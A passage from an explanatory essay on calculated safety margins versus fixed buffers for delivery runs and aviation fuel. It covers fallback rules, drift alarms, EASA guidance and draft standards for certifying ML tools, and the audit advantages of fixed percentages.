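Even after a margin passes its tests, the operator needs a rule for when to stop using it. The operator can check the inputs before each decision and fall back if they lie outside the calibration data or resemble very few past cases. It can also fall back after too many misses. With a 1% target, the depot might set the limit at four misses in any block of 100 runs. If the margin is correct, about 2% of blocks would reach that limit, or roughly one a year at 20 runs a day. If the miss rate rose to 5%, 74% of blocks would reach it. Drift alarms can respond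 sooner, but like miss counts, they respond only after errors have occurred. Checking inputs can prevent the first miss, but only if the change is visible in the inputs.

The fallback also has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it. If the depot returned to its flat buffer in an unfamiliar storm, it would cut the margin from 25 minutes to 15. The depot should use the larger of the two, or postpone the run. Falling back also requires spare capacity, which the depot won't have if the time saved has already led it to schedule more runs or sell a van.

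### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's 2024 guidance is not binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. It divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, which more data won't remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training data don't cover all the intended conditions. Applicants should list and classify the sources of both. They should also assess how randomness affects the whole system and allow for it without compromising safety.

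Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA asks for conservative estimates of how often the model will fail, and for margins to allow for the difference between performance on training data and on new data. It warns that these errors are averages, a limitation shared by marginal coverage, and that applicants must take this into account. Applicants should look for conditions with unusually large errors and find ways to reduce the risk there.

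Applicants must also define the operating conditions for which they designed the system, detect inputs outside those conditions, and keep the operation safe when such inputs occur. EASA considers this relatively simple for tables of data, which most fuel and reserve models use, but much harder for images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a model.

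EASA is still preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests asking whether validation covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and how operators will detect drift. It also says that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. A dispatcher can't easily check a calculated fuel margin that way, so an airline that relies on one would probably need to have the tool qualified.

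The proposal could also restrict margins that update themselves. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that certified systems may not learn during operation, and that updates must go through a controlled process. Adaptive conformal inference does not change the model, but its margin depends on recent outcomes. A regulator could reasonably treat it as learning or as a fixed procedure tested in advance. Recalibrating offline each month would fit the proposal more clearly.

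A draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has a similar limit. Its first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't adapt in use, and it excludes the most safety-critical functions, according to a presentation by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), the bodies developing the standard. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), also recommends that early applications use fixed models that operate only within defined conditions.

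### Why an operator might keep the fixed buffer

A fixed buffer can absorb hazards that no one has measured, as the depot's flat 15 minutes did on most dry runs during the roadworks. Planners can't rebut this argument for a fixed buffer by collecting more data of the same kind, because a hazard missing from the records is also missing from every backtest.

Fixed buffers are also easy to audit. An inspector with a calculator can check that a flight carries 5% contingency fuel, whereas checking a calculated margin requires the data, the code and someone who understands both. Fixed buffers are harder to manipulate too. An airline under pressure to cut costs could drop outliers, shorten the history or regroup its routes until the calculated margin falls, and each change might look reasonable by itself.

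However, a fixed buffer protects against unknown hazards most on easy days, when ordinary delays leave more of it unused, and least on hard days, when those delays have already used it up. An operator can deliberately keep some of this protection by adding a set allowance to the calculated margin. Data cannot determine the right size for that allowance, so someone has to choose it and justify the choice.

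Confirming that a buffer is 5% doesn't show an inspector whether 5% is enough. With a calculated margin, the operator can give the inspector a dated list of bounds and outcomes, and anyone can count the misses. Manipulation becomes much harder if the operator also has to register its method in advance and let someone else hold the test data. Fixed percentages can be manipulated too. An airline that predicts 5,700 kg of trip fuel instead of 6,000 kg cuts the fuel load by 315 kg while still complying with the 5% rule.

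The argument about unknown hazards is the hardest to answer, but it applies only to reducing a margin. The depot would lose some time if it wrongly raised its wet margin from 15 minutes to 25, but wrongly cutting its dry margin from 15 minutes to 5 would remove protection it may not have known it had. It could therefore raise the wet margin after a short trial, but should wait for a much longer record before cutting the dry one.
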